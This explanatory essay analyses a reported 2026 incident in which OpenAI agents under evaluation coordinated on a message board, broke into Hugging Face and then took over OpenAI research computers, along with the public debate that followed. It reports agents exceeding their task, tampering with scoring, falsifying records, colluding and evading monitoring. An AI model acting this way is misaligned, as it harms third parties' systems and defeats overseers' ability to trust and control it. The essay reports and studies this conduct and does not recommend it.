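Two employees of the evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

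The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They also tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, falsify their records and tamper with the scoring. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing by running risky experiments for the benefit of the others.

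OpenAI had never turned on the check they were trying to defeat. The flags they already had would have passed.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full control of a cluster of its research computers. An alert that day led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove confidential information, though METR said it had marked any cut that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators had to use AI to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their scope did not include how the behavior arose in training. The only account of that is OpenAI's, which is easier to believe because it is fairly unflattering to the company.

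### Leaky sandboxes, bad management or loss of control

LeCun blamed the sandboxes, which he told Forlini were "leaky and horribly designed". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed."

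| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky sandboxes | Agents do their task and cause harm only because a barrier failed | The agents got out through the software service | Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task |
| Bad management | OpenAI missed warnings and left out safeguards that would have worked | It did both | Little, but this doesn't explain why the agents attacked |
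| Early loss of control | Agents go beyond their task, hide what they do and carry on when somebody blocks them | They did all of this to some extent | The falsified records seem to have been meant for the scorer, not for people; some agents refused; OpenAI could stop the tests once it noticed |

Bessent's explanation has the most evidence behind it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with an outage on July 5 didn't know how much that mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the board. They then restarted the tests, and within days the agents had built another board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation either. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't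 running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

But Bessent was answering a question about responsibility. If a tiger escapes because a keeper left the gate open, the zoo is to blame, but the neighbors still need to know that the tiger leaves when it can. LeCun's explanation also overlooks the agents' behavior. The sandboxes did fail, partly because of flaws that nobody knew about until the agents found them. But a sandbox is a precaution against a program that might try to get out, so blaming the sandbox concedes that these agents tried.

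The case for an early loss of control is also weaker than it sounds. Some agents read the board and left. One called the others' behavior "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another stopped because it had no permission to damage real systems, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorization. These agents were easily led, which is a serious fault, but they don't look like a group with a settled plan to escape.

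After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this test. That is good evidence for LeCun's view that engineers can make such systems much safer. But these controls help less when there are many agents. If 5 percent of 20,000 agents would attack without them, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10. Ten agents are much weaker than 1,000, but a single agent started the message board.

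### Whether they did what they were asked

LeCun also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." If he meant that they were following their instructions, he was wrong about at least some of the agents. The one that stopped because it lacked permission had written that its task was to attack the assigned program, "not external HF" (Hugging Face).

LeCun was closer to the truth if he meant what OpenAI had trained the agents to do. The company found that agents had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had then reinforced the cheating. But on that reading, his sentence supports Stuart Russell, who used the example of a coffee-fetching robot to warn that a machine could pursue the objective people gave it by means they didn't foresee.

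The choice of tasks suggests the same thing. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. In *Instrumental Choices*, the study of office work, models also broke rules mostly when the official procedure had stopped working.

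LeCun could reply that OpenAI set a bad objective, and that the machines he proposes would have guardrails they couldn't ignore. But he relies on capable engineers to choose good objectives, and OpenAI's very capable engineers rewarded cheating without meaning to. They caught the problem and began to correct it, as LeCun would expect, but only after the agents had broken into two companies' systems.

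Neither man's theory fully explains what happened. Russell's coffee robot knows what counts as success. An agent that only maximized its actual score would have handed in its flag on the first day, but these agents spent days trying to satisfy a scorer they had imagined. Russell's robot also has no reason to sacrifice itself for other robots. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized cooperation began because it had trained agents to work in teams on other tasks, and they carried the habit over. If so, to prevent it, its engineers would have had to foresee the side effects of a good objective as well as the faults of a bad one.

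### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's letter

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 26-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a post that spread widely, he wrote that people at the two companies "earnestly believe [AI] could kill us all by the end of the decade." *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at no more than 10 percent, which he called low. These statements are good evidence of what some employees believe. They don't show that the employees are right, though people who work with unreleased models may know things outsiders don't.

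A few days later Amodei (2026) published a letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had long argued that a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and push its rivals to compete on safety. In the letter he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that this wasn't enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a more capable system that behaved like OpenAI's agents could do far more damage. He thought that within six to twelve months such agents might be able to take over large numbers of computers and cause losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

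He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to what employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with China. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Bessent said that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" and that the government would not shield them from liability. He was right that Anthropic could slow down, but a company that does so alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, which is why Amodei wanted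 an agreement.

### "The worst marketing campaign"

LeCun answered in the interview Forlini published on October 1. He said it is destructive for the public when Amodei and Altman tell people AI could kill everyone, and called it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." He called Amodei "deluded" and later "crazy", and attributed the fear inside AI companies to effective altruism, which he considers "super toxic".

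Earlier in 2026 LeCun had accused company leaders of talking up the danger to make their products look powerful. The two complaints are hard to reconcile. A sales pitch can fail, but the worse the warnings are for business, the more likely the people giving them are sincere. Calling Amodei deluded fits this better than calling him a salesman, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Most of what LeCun said about effective altruism was about the people who hold the fear, not their reasons for it.

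Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, called demands for a slowdown "theater" in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He said that once AI companies have public shareholders, they will be able to excuse a missed target by claiming that they were busy saving humanity. He also thought that young employees who resign in protest enjoy the attention and have already secured their stock options, but he gave no evidence that this was true of Coxon.

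Jordan called superintelligence a "science-fiction term". He objected to an argument he attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, that because we understand how the brain works, we can reproduce it in silicon, make endless copies, and combine what they all learn until their intelligence grows exponentially. Jordan found none of these steps credible. His doubt about the first is well founded, since nobody has a full account of how the brain works. But the argument may not need that step, because engineers can copy a useful program whether or not it resembles a brain. The agents on the message board also combined what they learned, though crudely. METR concluded that together they reached results that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But they also got in each other's way and never found a general method of fooling the scorer, so this was far from exponential growth.

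The day after the Anthropic employees' posts, Cal Newport had argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making LLMs bigger won't be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that models will design better versions of themselves as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. I. J. Good's paper shows that the idea is that old, but Claude was by then leading some of Anthropic's AI research under supervision. Newport needed to explain why such research would stop short of superintelligence, and the age of the idea doesn't explain it.

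Newport was more persuasive about the harm. He compared OpenAI's test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway, hoping one would avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. Jordan said that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. Both men attributed the break-in to recklessness, and Newport blamed the companies' belief that they were racing toward superintelligence. One of his readers objected that models from Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot had also escaped from sandboxes. If so, beliefs particular to OpenAI and Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

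David Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture a year earlier. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, applied the charge to the September letter, arguing that costly rules would crush new companies while Anthropic could easily afford them. It also questioned METR's independence, because METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The connection is relevant, but it matters less for the facts of the break-in, because OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, published an account that agrees with METR's on the main points.

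A limit on pace would restrict the leading company first, so Anthropic would lose something by slowing down. But if an agreement also slowed its competitors, Anthropic could keep its lead while spending less. The charge is therefore stronger against the proposed limits on pace than against outside evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but concluded that this was a reason not to let the industry regulate itself, especially when the man proposing the rules was in the lead.

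### The accord and the new name for AI

Two days before LeCun's interview appeared, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The nonbinding accord relies on companies to regulate themselves with help from independent auditors, according to El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة*. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year.

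This gives Amodei part of the first step in his plan, but nothing that would slow anyone down. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required outside audits. An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a reason not to be too critical, which is a familiar problem in accounting.

An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the legal definition of AI stayed the same, so the order changes only what officials call it. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* mocked the order as a way to take something frightening, inflate its name and sell it as a national triumph.

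The government's term "Super Intelligence" now covers even a program that sorts mail. This makes it very easy to defend the empowerment view by accident. An official can truthfully say that Super Intelligence already helps doctors read scans, and a listener may conclude that a machine far more capable than any human would be just as helpful. Similarly, a person who wants to ban superintelligence in the older sense can now sound as if she wants to ban the mail sorter. Jordan has complained since 2019 that the name "artificial intelligence" was misleading and would cause hysteria. He told Cerf that when "AI" stopped being enough, people began talking about AGI, and then about superintelligence.

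Trump called the warnings about human extinction a "hoax", but his administration did not entirely ignore the danger. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reported on October 3 that the United States would propose a system through which it and China would warn each other about AI incidents. Bessent said his discussions with the Chinese had covered agents that escape control. He evidently thinks that managers are to blame for such agents but that governments should still prepare for them.

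### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company would continue smaller-scale research. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new model to speed up its own research. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

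In the letter *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He wrote that the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. LeCun could agree with that, but the two men differ over whether companies will take enough care without more time and without laws that require it.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length, presumably because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals aren't waiting. At that rate, gaining one of the extra years Amodei had hoped for in September would take 120 to 180 such delays. The forecast doesn't measure what Anthropic might do with the six weeks, and better security could be worth having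 even if dangerous models arrive almost as soon. The delay is also a partial answer to Bessent, who had told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, and to Jordan, who had said the companies knew they would keep going.

Amodei is the clearest case of someone who changed his mind, since he said so and then acted on it. OpenAI changed what it was prepared to do, pausing some training after the break-in, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Newport still considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but he wrote that the Anthropic employees' statements were his "last straw" and that he now wants somebody to intervene.

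Jordan and LeCun saw no reason to reconsider. While LeCun worked at Meta, he called Amodei "deluded" and suggested he might instead be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt," according to The Decoder. By October 2026, LeCun was calling Amodei honest, Perfil reports.
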